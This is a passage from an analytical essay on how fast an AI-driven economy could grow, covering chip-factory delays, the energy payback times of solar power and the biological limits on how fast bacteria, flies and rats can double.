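Binder replied that chip production is a small share of the capital needed, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that more production capacity can make up for long lead times. The reader was not persuaded that spending could expand such a complex industry by so much, and suggested that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling, if not at the first. Binder had not studied the industry in detail and accepted that the broad categories in the data could hide a bottleneck.

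The delay equation helps settle part of this disagreement. Suppose a chip factory has an effective lag of two years, which is roughly what Wei's figures imply if half of the building time and half of the time to reach full output count as delay. Two years may be somewhat too long, because the building accounts for only 20–40% of the cost and most of the expensive machines arrive late in construction.

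If the economy doubles every year, it will be four times as large when the factory is ready two years later, so builders have to start four times as much chip capacity as the present economy needs. For illustration, if chip factories would take 0.2% of all investment with no delay, they would take 0.8% with a two-year delay. Binder's answer works well in this case.

Building chip factories in advance works much less well at the faster growth rates in Part 3. An economy that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, and the same chip factories would take more than a tenth of all investment. An economy that doubles every month would grow about 17-million-fold in two years. Advance building could not keep up with that, so chip factories would have to become much quicker to build or the economy would have to need far fewer new chips.

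Part 3 gives chip factories a separate start-up delay and includes the three months that wafers take to make. But it assumes that AI would cut both to about a third, so its doubling times of four to eight months depend on AI overcoming much of the problem that Wei describes.

Another reader suggested that production of EUV machines might be hard to scale up, but that production of older kinds of chip would be easier. Many motors, sensors and machine tools can use older chips, which would leave the advanced ones for AI. ASML's plans do not yet show faster growth in the machines that make older chips. ASML expects to make about 130 immersion machines, the most capable of the older type, in 2026, and plans the same 30% increases for them as for EUV machines. However, other companies also make the older type, and its technology is easier to copy.

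## How long an energy system takes to repay its own energy

Building a factory takes energy, and so does building the power plants that supply it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make, counting everything from the raw materials onward, and delivers 10 MJ a day. It takes ten days to produce enough energy to make a second panel, and this period is called its energy payback time. An economy that ran on such panels could not grow faster than the panels could produce the energy used to make them, even if robots could build a factory overnight.

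### Payback time as a speed limit

Call the payback time T. If a fleet of panels puts all its output into making more panels, it adds a fraction 1/T of itself per unit of time. This gives

λ ≤ 1/T, so the doubling time is at least 0.693 × T.

An energy system with a payback time of one year cannot double in less than about eight months, and a payback time of ten days lowers that limit to about a week. Real economies grow more slowly than this limit because they need energy for other things. An energy system with payback time T that grows at a rate λ spends a share λT of its output on its own expansion. With a payback time of one year, growth at 0.5 per year would take half of the output.

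Energy researchers described this limit long before Part 4 of Binder's series built on it. Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010), in *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*, identified a critical growth rate at which a group of energy systems yields no net energy, however well each one performs. No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012) cites a 2009 conference paper by J. M. Pearce for the similar rule that renewable technologies cut emissions overall only if they grow more slowly than the inverse of their payback time.

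The solar industry once grew so fast that it used more energy than its panels produced. MIT Energy Initiative's *Making Good Energy Choices* (2016) estimates that this lasted until some time between 2012 and 2014. Other power plants made up the difference. A new energy system could also draw on other plants during its first few doublings, but not once it provided most of the world's supply.

### Payback times of present-day solar power

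*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the energy payback time of silicon solar power at about one year, depending on location. The previous year's edition (Fraunhofer ISE, 2025) gives 0.9 years for southern Europe and 1.1 for the north. Large American solar farms may repay their energy sooner. In *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems*, Smith, Sekar and colleagues (2024) calculate 0.6 years for a typical installation in Kansas, with a range from 0.5 years in Phoenix to 1.2 in Seattle.

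These figures look better than they would in an all-solar economy because of how the studies count energy. A fuel-burning power grid turns only about 35% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so the studies credit each unit of solar electricity with saving almost three units of fuel. This is fair for the electricity that panel factories use, because the studies count that as fuel too. But it is too generous for the coal and gas that factories burn for heat, because an all-solar economy would have to replace that heat with electricity, roughly unit for unit.

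Smith and colleagues' results give an upper limit for this effect. Over a 30-year life, their Kansas system uses 0.07 units of fuel energy for every unit of electricity it delivers. Repaying each unit of fuel energy with one unit of electricity would take about two years. The payback time in delivered electricity should therefore lie between 0.6 and two years. Binder's figure of 1.6 years, which comes from the American input-output tables, falls inside that range.

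*Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) cites two much more pessimistic analyses, which put the energy return of a whole renewable system at around 5, meaning that it delivers five times the energy invested in it. If such a system lasted 25 years, it would take five years to repay that energy, and doubling would take at least three and a half years. Lemoine also cites researchers who think the return is already fairly large and will rise.

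### How fast an all-solar economy could grow today

Binder calculates a payback time for every industry, not only energy. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including whatever its suppliers use. The calculation assumes that factories run day and night and that the economy no longer needs offices and other human overhead.

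| Industry | Payback with today's energy mix | Payback with solar electricity only |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the economy** | **1.15 per year** | **0.48 per year** |

With solar panels as the only source of energy, the electric power industry takes far longer to copy itself than any other industry. The economy's maximum growth rate falls by nearly 60%, and its doubling time rises from 7 months to 17. In Part 1 of the series, switching to clean energy lowered the growth rate by about 40%. If the larger reduction also applied to an economy using the best-supported redesigns in Part 3, its doubling time would be about a year and a half instead of one year.

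Other constraints also limit growth, so even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling every five or six months.

### Solar, fossil fuels and nuclear power

Fossil fuels allow faster growth than today's solar panels do. But after five doublings with the same methods, the economy would burn 32 times as much coal, oil and gas as it does now. Binder expects the carbon dioxide to become a serious problem long before reserves run out.

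Binder estimates that the energy payback time of nuclear, solar or fossil power could in principle fall to days or weeks. Nuclear power could supply a much larger economy, but large reactors take a long time to build, and fusion plants, if they worked, would probably take even longer. Wind turbines repay their energy within a few months, according to a Stanford researcher quoted in Scientific American, but Binder considers wind and hydropower too limited in scale.

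That leaves solar power, which uses panels that factories can make in small, identical units. Lemoine's growth model gives another reason to treat solar differently, because solar panels are the only energy source in the model that can drive long-run growth in output per person without better technology. A coal mine needs labour and machines for as long as it runs, and an oil company needs new deposits, whereas machines and energy can turn common minerals into panels. This growth could happen if robots built the panels and other robots built those robots. It also requires energy to be productive enough at making more energy. That requirement supports the logic of the payback limit, but the model does not test Binder's numbers.

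### The least energy that chemistry allows

Engineers can shorten the payback time by using less energy to produce each kilogram of material or by using fewer kilograms. Thermodynamics limits how far the energy per kilogram can fall. Iron ore, for example, is iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the method. Chemists calculate this minimum from the Gibbs free energy, a measure of the useful work that a chemical change requires or releases.

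| Material | Minimum energy (MJ per kg) | Present energy (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 6.6 | 13 |
| Aluminium | 29 | 76 |
| Polyethylene | 17.5 | 28 |
| Copper | below zero | 37 |

The 76 MJ figure for aluminium includes the fuel that power stations burn to make the smelter's electricity. Excluding the losses in generating that electricity, the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

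The theoretical minimum energy needed to produce copper is below zero because burning the sulphur in its ore releases more energy than separating the metal takes. In practice, copper still takes a lot of energy to produce because miners have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

Better chemistry could therefore cut the energy needed to make materials severalfold, but not a hundredfold. Making panels lighter offers a much larger reduction. A standard module weighs 11.6 kg per square metre, according to Fraunhofer ISE, and two-thirds of that is glass.

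Gradual improvement would not be enough either. The energy payback time of silicon panels has fallen by 15.7% with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, cutting it from a year to ten days would take 21 doublings, which would bring cumulative production to about two million times the number of panels made so far.

### A solar power system designed to copy itself

Binder's design starts with a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would roll out over the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 g per square metre, less than a hundredth as much as a present-day module. Two half-micrometre-thick layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. The upper layer absorbs visible light, and the lower one absorbs the infrared that passes through.

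The film has to last only one year, since durability is worth little in an economy that doubles every few weeks. Over its life, the full system would return about 35 times the energy spent on it, compared with about 20 times for today's panels in Sicily, by Fraunhofer ISE's estimate. The returns are similar, but Binder's design would deliver them in one year instead of twenty.

At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. With 25% efficiency and some allowance for dust and heat, the film delivers an average of 40 watts per square metre. Making a square metre takes 4.1 MJ, which the film generates in about 28 hours. Nearly half of the manufacturing energy goes into the plastic sheets, more than a quarter into two micrometres of aluminium oxide that keep out moisture, and only 7% into the perovskite.

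The rest of the system has three parts:

- *Cables and converters* collect the current and raise its voltage. Binder uses ordinary silicon switches, even though they need a heavier iron core, because crystals of the better material, silicon carbide, grow too slowly.
- *Aluminium power lines* on steel towers carry the electricity at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential.
- *Iron-air batteries* store it overnight. Charging turns iron ore into metal, and discharging lets the metal rust. The ore is almost free, but the batteries return only about 55% of the electricity that goes into them.

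The panels account for a small part of the total energy that goes into the system. The energy payback time depends mostly on how far the electricity has to travel and whether the system stores any.

| Distance to the factories | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| On site | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

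Batteries more than double the payback time when power is used on site, but shorten it when power is sent over long distances. Without storage, a line carries a large current at noon and none at night. Because resistance wastes far more energy at high currents, that line needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as one that carries the same energy steadily. When a system with storage sends power 1,000 km, cables, converters and lines account for nearly two-thirds of the energy needed to build the system, storage for a fifth and panels for a sixth.

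If every process used only the minimum energy its chemistry requires, the energy payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. Putting the factories next to the panels would shorten it by almost as much without any new chemistry.

### Energy to build the factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double every week, but this figure leaves out the energy needed to build aluminium smelters, plastics plants and other factories. Today that energy is negligible per unit of output because factories produce for decades. In a fast-growing economy, however, most factories are new and have produced very little.

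Building an aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 million MJ, and a year of its output embodies about 62 million MJ. The cell therefore has to run for 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. Binder calls this the cell's breakeven time.

If capital grows at a rate λ, its average age is 1/λ. A factory with a breakeven time of τ then adds a fraction λτ to the energy needed to make its product. At a growth rate of 0.05 per day, the smelting cell, which has a breakeven time of 16 days, adds 0.05 × 16, or 80%, to the energy needed to make aluminium.

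Adding this up over all 36 processes in the supply chain gives a total payback time of T + λS. Here T is the direct payback time, and S is the sum of each process's share of T multiplied by its breakeven time. The growth rate can be at most 1 divided by the total, so

1 = λT + λ²S.

For the system with storage and 1,000 km lines, T is 10.4 days and S is 154 days². Solving for λ gives about 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. At that rate, 56% of the electricity goes into the new power system and 44% into the factories that make it.

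Delays lengthen the doubling time further. Binder estimates that most materials take a day or two to process and most factories take two to three weeks to build, or up to five weeks for those with the hottest furnaces. A solar field finished at dusk also produces nothing until morning.

| Design | T (days) | S (days²) | Doubling time without delays | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
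| On site, no storage | 1.7 | 77 | 7 days | 9 days |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 | 66 | 7 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 154 | 13 days | 16 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 443 | 19 days | 23 days |

The factories matter most in the fastest design, where they take more than four-fifths of the energy. Even if its panels and cables took no energy, its doubling time would fall only from 6.7 days to about 6. Once the payback time is below a few days, lighter factories therefore shorten the doubling time much more than thinner panels do.

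### How much the unproven parts matter

Nobody has built a system like this, and some of its parts exist only in laboratories. The table shows how the result, before delays, changes when one assumption at a time is changed in the design with storage and 1,000 km lines. Binder calculated the row for today's factories, and the other rows come from the equation.

| Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|
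| None | 13 days |
| The whole system lasts only 30 days | 16 days |
| Panels take ten times as much energy | 22 days |
| Storage takes ten times as much energy | 23 days |
| Factories need as much capital as today's | 32 days |
| Panels match published estimates for all-perovskite cells | at least 4 months |

Perovskite durability has little effect on the growth rate. Even if the whole system lasted only three months, the doubling time would barely change. Short-lived panels would become a serious burden later, when growth slowed and most production went into replacements. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (Sekkat, Dong et al., 2026) describes the lifetime of perovskite cells as less certain than silicon's 25–30 years. Outdoor prototypes already pass standard industrial tests for damp heat and repeated heating and cooling, but Binder's film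 would have much thinner protection, so these tests do not show that it would survive a year outdoors.

The energy needed to make the panels is a bigger uncertainty. Sekkat and colleagues reviewed estimates of payback time and found a median of 0.33 years for panels with two perovskite layers, compared with 1.5 years for silicon. The perovskite figure supports Binder's choice of material, but it is about a hundred times the 28 hours that Binder calculates for the film. Sekkat and colleagues caution that the estimates are preliminary, and they attribute much of the environmental impact to vacuum deposition, transparent electrodes and protective layers. Binder avoids heavy glass and assumes mature mass production, both of which could greatly reduce the energy needed, although manufacturers still struggle to produce large perovskite panels quickly and consistently.

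Efficiency is less of a concern. Sekkat and colleagues report that all-perovskite cells have reached 30.1% in the laboratory, slightly above the 28% record that Binder cites to support the 25% assumption.

The batteries in Binder's design need a catalyst that lasts a year, but in tests it has worked for only hundreds of hours. Simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency only slightly, from about 55% to 50%. Switching to lithium-ion batteries would slow growth more. Today's batteries clearly work at scale, since Philipps and Warmuth report that solar and wind plants are now the cheapest sources of electricity even with batteries included. But Binder estimates that lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for each unit of energy stored. If they also took ten times as much energy to make, the doubling time would be about 23 days, or somewhat less because they waste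 less electricity.

The factories are the least tested part of the design. Anthropic's Claude models helped design the power system, worked out the lightest plant that could run each process for a year and estimated how long each would take to build. Binder compared the ten most important plants with today's industries. Most weighed from a sixth as much to the same as their present-day equivalents, and two weighed more. The transport fleet weighed a nineteenth as much, mainly because trucks today stand idle for much of the time. The calculation with today's factories doesn't use the models' plant designs, and its result of 32 days is probably the most useful single figure in Part 4.

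That figure still leaves out construction time. Two to three weeks for a factory is far shorter than the three to six months that Binder expects from robot crews elsewhere in the series. Tesla took about eight months to build its Shanghai factory. If builders spend energy evenly over a construction time B, the factory term in the equation is multiplied by (e^(λB) − 1)/(λB). With Binder's light factories, the doubling time is about 24 days if construction takes three months, 33 days if it takes six months and 51 days if it takes a year. If factories were as capital-heavy as today's and each took six months to build, the energy system would double in roughly two months.

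Doubling within one or two months therefore remains possible under most of these changes, while doubling in 9 to 16 days requires nearly every favorable assumption to hold. The main exception is the energy needed to make perovskite panels. If mass production could not bring it far below the published estimates, the energy system would take at least four months to double, even if everything else matched Binder's design.

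### Robots, vehicles and chips

All these figures leave out the robots, trucks and computers that the energy system needs, as well as the machine tools that make them. Including any of these can only slow growth, so the result is an upper limit on growth, not an estimate for the whole economy.

An economy might take several months to double even if its energy system could double in two weeks. Similarly, with today's methods, the machine tool industry's own payback time of 29 days would allow it to double every 20 days, but the whole economy needs seven months.

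Binder argues that mining and smelting would probably not slow growth much, but that complex machinery might, because robots, vehicles and chips have long supply chains. The limits for these products are also harder to work out from basic physics. Demand for some elements, including caesium and iodine, would exceed known reserves after a few doublings of world power.

An energy system that doubled every 16 days would grow about 50-fold in the three months it takes to make an advanced chip.

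## How fast living things double and what sets their limits

An energy system that doubled every two weeks would grow extraordinarily fast for an industry, but far more slowly than some bacteria, which double in less than ten minutes. These bacteria show that matter can copy itself that quickly, and biologists know in some detail what stops them from growing faster.

The table gives approximate doubling times when food is plentiful, the temperature is right and few individuals die.

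| Organism | Doubling time | What it feeds on |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium | 9–10 minutes | warm, salty meat broth |
| *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium | about 20 minutes | warm nutrient broth |
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | about 2 hours | light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals |
| Duckweed, a small floating plant | 1–2 days | light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals |
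| Fruit flies | a few days | yeast and rotting fruit |
| Rats | about 6 weeks | grain and scraps |
| Humans | decades | a mixed diet |

The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* grows faster than any other known organism, according to *Biological, genomic, and biogeographic characterization of two lytic phages infecting Vibrio natriegens*. Maida, Bosi and colleagues (2013), in *Draft Genome Sequence of the Fast-Growing Bacterium Vibrio natriegens Strain DSMZ 759*, credit Eagon with the first measurement of its doubling time, 9.8 minutes, in 1962. *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens* gives a more recent figure of 9.4 minutes. *E. coli* doubles in about 20 minutes in standard conditions, according to *Fast-Growing Engineered Microbes*.

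The record doubling time depends on the growth medium. In a broth of brain and heart tissue with three added salts, *V. natriegens* takes 15 minutes to double. *Chasing bacterial chassis for metabolic engineering* reports that it takes 9.8 minutes when sea salt replaces those three salts. According to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*, researchers have seen doubling times below ten minutes mainly in rich broths and only for short periods. No bacterium could keep up such a pace for long. Even if a single *E. coli* cell, which weighs about a trillionth of a gram, doubled only every 20 minutes, its descendants would weigh about 4,700 tonnes after a day.

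### The time a ribosome needs to copy itself

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a ribosome is the molecular machine that links the amino acids together. Ribosomes themselves consist partly of protein. An *E. coli* ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids and can link at most about 17 a second, so making the protein for another ribosome takes it

7,500 / 17 ≈ 440 seconds,

or a little over seven minutes. Belliveau, Chure and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth*, call this a hard limit on how fast a bacterium like *E. coli* can replicate, and credit Dill and colleagues, among others, with pointing it out earlier. At 20 amino acids a second, the time falls to just over six minutes. Abner, Šverns and colleagues (2023), in *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems*, calculate almost exactly six.

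Having more ribosomes does not remove the limit, because each extra ribosome must also be copied, as *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) points out for self-copying machines in general. By contrast, a cell that takes in sugar too slowly can make more of the proteins that carry sugar through its membrane.

Seven minutes is the time a ribosome needs to make as much protein as it contains, analogous to a solar panel's energy payback time. If each ribosome made a whole copy by itself, the number of ribosomes would double every seven minutes. But a ribosome's protein comes in about 50 separate pieces, which different ribosomes can make at the same time. If finished ribosomes join the work in a steady stream, the shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 times the seven minutes, or about five minutes. The growth equation that Belliveau and colleagues use implies the same figure,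 although they describe its maximum as a doubling time of about seven minutes.

### Why real bacteria are slower

No cell consists only of ribosomes. It also needs enzymes, a membrane, DNA and much else, and its ribosomes have to make all the protein for these. Belliveau and colleagues write the growth rate as

λ = r × Φ × f / L,

where r is the number of amino acids a ribosome links per second, L is the number of amino acids in a ribosome, Φ is the share of the cell's protein that is in ribosomes, and f is the fraction of ribosomes at work. When *E. coli* grows quickly, f is close to 1. To double every 20 minutes, it therefore needs about a quarter of its protein in ribosomes. If the ribosomes of *V. natriegens* are the same size and speed, it needs more than half.

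A cell can't use all its protein for ribosomes, because it needs some for other tasks. *Systems and Photosystems* divides bacterial protein into a fixed share for upkeep, a share for ribosomes and a share for taking in and processing nutrients. Because the upkeep share is fixed, a cell that needs more protein for nutrients has less for ribosomes. Cyanobacteria need a great deal of protein to capture light and carbon dioxide, which probably explains much of the gap between their two-hour doubling time and the 20 minutes of *E. coli*.

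Abner and colleagues measured the cost of this extra machinery by adding parts to a model cell one group at a time.

| What the model cell has to copy | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Ribosomal protein only | 6 minutes |
| Ribosomal protein and the enzymes that make amino acids | 16 minutes |
| The same, with RNA and the enzymes that make it | 19 minutes |
| A whole simple cell that makes its own building blocks | 41 minutes |
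| A whole simple cell that takes ready-made building blocks from its food | 16 minutes |

In the second row, making amino acids takes 200 chemical reactions. Each reaction needs its own enzyme, and copying each enzyme adds three seconds to the doubling time, so all 200 add ten minutes. Cells with more ribosomes don't take longer, because they also have more machinery to do the copying. In this model, doubling time depends more on how many different kinds of parts a cell has than on its total number of parts.

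The last two rows show how much a bacterium gains from rich food. Broth supplies amino acids and other building blocks, so the cell doesn't have to produce them or copy the enzymes that do. The bacteria at the top of the first table are fast partly because other organisms have already made many of the molecules they need. The model is only approximate. It uses figures for *E. coli* and leaves out cell parts that don't help with copying, and *V. natriegens* doubles in well under the model's 16-minute limit.

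RNA causes a second bottleneck. It makes up about two-thirds of a ribosome's mass, and a different machine, RNA polymerase, makes it. Klumpp, in *Speed Limit for Cell Growth*, explains a limit that Sarah Kostinski and Shlomi Reuveni derived from this arrangement in 2020. Ribosomes make the protein for polymerases, and polymerases make the RNA for ribosomes. Suppose a ribosome takes a time a to make its share of polymerases, and a polymerase takes a time b to make the RNA for one ribosome. If there are R ribosomes and P polymerases, then R grows at P/b and P grows at R/a. Both can grow at the same rate λ only if

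λ² = 1/(ab), so λ = 1/√(ab).

This is a small version of the calculation for an economy with two industries that build each other's equipment. Kostinski and Reuveni give the minimum doubling time as √(ab).

The two limits favor opposite changes in a ribosome's composition. Other ribosomes need longer to make a ribosome with more protein, and polymerases need longer to make one with more RNA. Kostinski and Reuveni calculated that growth is fastest when a ribosome has about twice as much RNA as protein, which is close to its actual composition. The match is good evidence that both limits affect real cells, since natural selection would otherwise probably not have favored that ratio.

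Counts of RNA genes lead to a similar conclusion. Each group of ribosomal RNA genes can produce RNA for about one ribosome a second, and *E. coli* has seven groups. Belliveau and colleagues find that these genes have to run near their maximum rate once cells double faster than about every 40 minutes. They suggest that this helps explain why *E. coli* rarely doubles in less than 20 minutes. According to *Is faster always better?*, *V. natriegens* has at least 13 such groups, as one would expect if they limit growth.

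Most other processes seem to have room to speed up. Belliveau and colleagues compared the amounts of about 4,000 proteins at 36 growth rates with the amounts cells would need. The proteins that bring in sugar, for example, take up only about 1% of the inner membrane. Space inside the cell may be tighter. *Colloidal Physics Modeling Reveals How Per-Ribosome Productivity Increases with Growth Rate* makes the speculative projection that an *E. coli* cell growing faster than any yet observed would eventually become so crowded that its molecules could hardly mix.

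### How a cell overlaps its work

*E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes, even though copying its chromosome takes about 40 minutes with the copying machinery working in both directions at once. The cell does this by starting new rounds of copying before earlier ones have finished, as *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* explains.

Belliveau and colleagues estimate that in fast-growing cells, about 70 minutes pass between the start of a round of DNA copying and the division that separates the two copies. A cell that doubles every 20 minutes therefore starts each round three and a half generations before that division. At any moment it has about 11 copies of the region where copying begins. Most of the ribosomal RNA genes are near that region, so the overlapping rounds also give the cell more places to make ribosomal RNA.

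Pugatch (2014), in *Catalytic Buffering for Optimal Scheduling of Self-Replication*, treats the cell as a factory that must schedule its tasks, some of which cannot start until others finish. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the shortest possible completion time, so adding workers to other tasks does not reduce that minimum.

A cell can shorten the critical path by keeping stocks. If it had to make its building blocks first, then its proteins and then its DNA, its doubling time would be the sum of the three times. If it starts with enough of everything, all three production lines can run at once, and the doubling time is that of the slowest line. If any stock is too small, some line has to wait. Pugatch shows that with large enough stocks, enzymes can take any available job in random order and still finish in the shortest possible time.

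The model also predicts how doubling times should vary from cell to cell. When several equally long production lines run side by side, the total time is that of the last to finish, so doubling times follow a characteristic skewed curve. Pugatch found that two sets of measurements on fast-growing *E. coli* fitted this curve after rescaling. This supports the idea that *E. coli* has no idle stages, but only indirectly, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

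### How much heat copying must release

A replicator without ribosomes might avoid the limit set by their speed, but thermodynamics applies to every replicator. Under the second law, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings, roughly their disorder, cannot fall. When a cell arranges loose molecules into an orderly copy of itself, it lowers their entropy, so it must raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much, mostly by releasing heat.

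England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, calculated a minimum amount of heat. The starting point is that a process which is very unlikely to run backwards must produce a lot of entropy. Let g be the rate at which a replicator copies itself, and let δ be the rate at which a new copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from. England's result is

entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ).

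For *E. coli*, the reverse process would be a cell turning back into food. Nobody has seen this happen, so England estimated an upper limit on its probability. It should be less likely than all 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links between amino acids in the cell's protein, breaking by themselves in the time one division takes. Each bond lasts about 600 years on average. This limit implies that a division must release at least about 42 units of heat per bond, where one unit is the typical thermal energy of a molecule. An *E. coli* cell growing at full speed in broth releases about 220 units per bond, less than six times the minimum.

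The figure of 220 converts to about 5 megajoules per kilogram of dry cell, less than half the energy steelmakers now use to make a kilogram of steel.

The factor of six is a rough estimate. In a preprint of the same paper, England (2012) used a simpler estimate of the chance that a cell falls apart and concluded that *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum.

Even if the estimate is right, it only weakly constrains how fast bacteria can grow. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* reported that bacteria could grow much faster and still obey the second law, because the minimum heat rises with the logarithm of the growth rate. If *E. coli* divided every two minutes instead of every 20, the minimum heat calculated by England's method would rise by only about 12%. England expected the slowest chemical reactions to limit growth far more than thermodynamics does.

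Physicists disagree about what the formula means. Ruelle derived the underlying relation between heat and irreversibility in a different way in *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) and considered it sound enough for England's biological argument. Kolchinsky accepts the general relation in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) but argues that it does not link heat to the growth and death rates that biologists measure.

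Part of the objection is mathematical. If each replicator has a constant chance of copying itself and a constant chance of turning back into its ingredients, the bound for a population of n becomes ln(g/δ) + ln n, which rises without limit as the population grows. But the entropy produced in making one more copy consists of a fixed part and a part that falls slightly as the population grows, so no real replicator could satisfy the bound. Kolchinsky concludes that replicators cannot turn back into their ingredients at a constant rate per individual.

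Dead bacteria break down into other things rather than back into sugar and oxygen, through reactions that have no fixed relation to the ones that built them. About one *E. coli* cell in 2,000 dies per generation. Putting that death rate into England's formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of heat for the whole cell, about one 50-billionth of the heat the cell actually produces. This minimum is less than the energy from splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel.

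Kolchinsky's criticism seems right for any claim that a replicator's death rate determines its minimum heat. It weakens the estimate for *E. coli* less, because that estimate uses the probability of a true reversal. However, Kolchinsky also doubts that anyone can reliably compare such tiny probabilities. On either view, thermodynamics allows replicators much faster than any known bacterium.

### Animals and the length of a generation

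A bacterium divides in two, so its doubling time is the same as its generation time. Animals can have many offspring but take longer to grow up. Suppose each female has R daughters that survive to breed, and T is the average time between a female's birth and the births of her daughters. The population multiplies by R every T, so e^(rT) = R, and its growth rate r is

r ≈ ln(R) / T.

The doubling time is therefore 0.693 × T / ln(R).

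| | Daughters per female (R) | Generation time (T) | Calculated doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 100 | 14 days | 2.1 days |
| Rat | 5 | 11 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| Human, very large families | 4 | 28 years | 14 years |

The results are close to the doubling times that Forethought cites for flies and rats, though the formula's doubling time for rats is slightly too short. An R of 5 is roughly the number of female pups in one litter, assuming half are female. A rat can have her first litter at about 11 weeks, and including further litters every five weeks would shorten the calculated doubling time to 3.6 weeks. Real rat populations probably take longer to double because some pups die and many females start breeding later.

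Human populations can also grow much more slowly than the formula allows. The world's population grew fastest in the 1960s, at about 2% a year, a rate that doubles it every 35 years. Most women had fewer than eight children, and many children died young.

Doubling time depends on the logarithm of R, so breeding sooner shortens it far more than having larger broods does. If a fruit fly had 200 daughters instead of 100, its doubling time would fall from 2.1 days to 1.8, but if it bred in half the time, its doubling time would fall to about one day. For a similar reason, construction delays matter a great deal in a fast-growing economy.

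### Body size

Larger organisms generally take longer to double. As a rough rule, the maximum growth rate varies with body mass M as

r ∝ M^(−1/4).

An organism 16 times as heavy therefore takes about twice as long to double, and one 10,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long. In 1974 the biologist Tom Fenchel compared many species and found that maximum growth rate scaled with body mass to the power of about −0.27 within each of three groups: single-celled organisms, cold-blooded animals and warm-blooded animals. At the same body mass, warm-blooded animals could multiply fastest and single-celled organisms slowest.

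The usual explanation is metabolism. An animal's total energy use rises with roughly the 3/4 power of its mass, so each kilogram of a large animal uses less energy than a kilogram of a small one. With less energy per kilogram, a large animal takes longer to build its own mass in new tissue.

A simple test of the rule is to predict the others from *E. coli*, which weighs a trillionth of a gram and doubles every 20 minutes.

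| | Approximate mass | Predicted doubling time | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 1 mg | 2.5 days | a few days |
| Rat | 300 g | 8 weeks | about 6 weeks |
| Human | 60 kg | 7 months | decades |

The rule works surprisingly well for flies and rats, given that a rat weighs 300 trillion times as much as the bacterium. Some of this is luck, since the comparison ignores the three groups' different baselines, and all three species breed unusually fast.

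Humans are the clearest exception. Even with four surviving daughters per woman, a human population takes 24 times as long to double as the rule predicts. People usually have one child at a time and take well over a decade to mature. Cyanobacteria are also slow for their size. Many have cells not much larger than those of *E. coli*, yet even the fastest take about six times as long to double. Cold also slows growth because it slows chemical reactions. A fly in a cool room breeds much later than one in a warm room. Belliveau and colleagues note that some microbes in the wild double only once a year, more slowly than rats.

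## Whether machines could copy themselves at biological speeds

Fruit flies and rats are the basis of Forethought's estimate of how fast an advanced industrial base could eventually copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar's argument has four steps:

1. To sustain growth that people value, self-copying machines must be complex enough to build, perhaps through many intermediate machines, everything in a modern economy.
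2. Bacteria may be too simple for that. Animals with brains can act on what they sense, so they are a better comparison.
3. Some of these animals double in days or weeks, so physics allows it.
4. Days or weeks is therefore a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could double.

The argument shows that fast copying is possible, but flies and rats only make more flies and rats, while step 1 requires machines that can make steel and power lines. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge part of this gap, noting that a computer chip will run any program but nobody can write instructions that a fly's brain would follow.

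The argument does not establish an upper bound on speed, because a fast-reproducing animal shows only that its own doubling time is achievable. One reader of the note had expected it to treat biology as a minimum for what a superintelligent designer could achieve, since evolution had no particular reason to find the shortest possible doubling time. That reasoning is right, so "days or weeks" is a guess at where the limit lies.

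The analogy with biology isn't a forecast, because biology has no bearing on what engineers will choose to build or when. Davidson and Hadshar note that people might choose to expand more slowly. The researcher Carl Shulman leaves a wider margin between biological and economic doubling times. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he starts from organisms that copy themselves in days and arrives at an economy that doubles every few months.

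### Ready-made food

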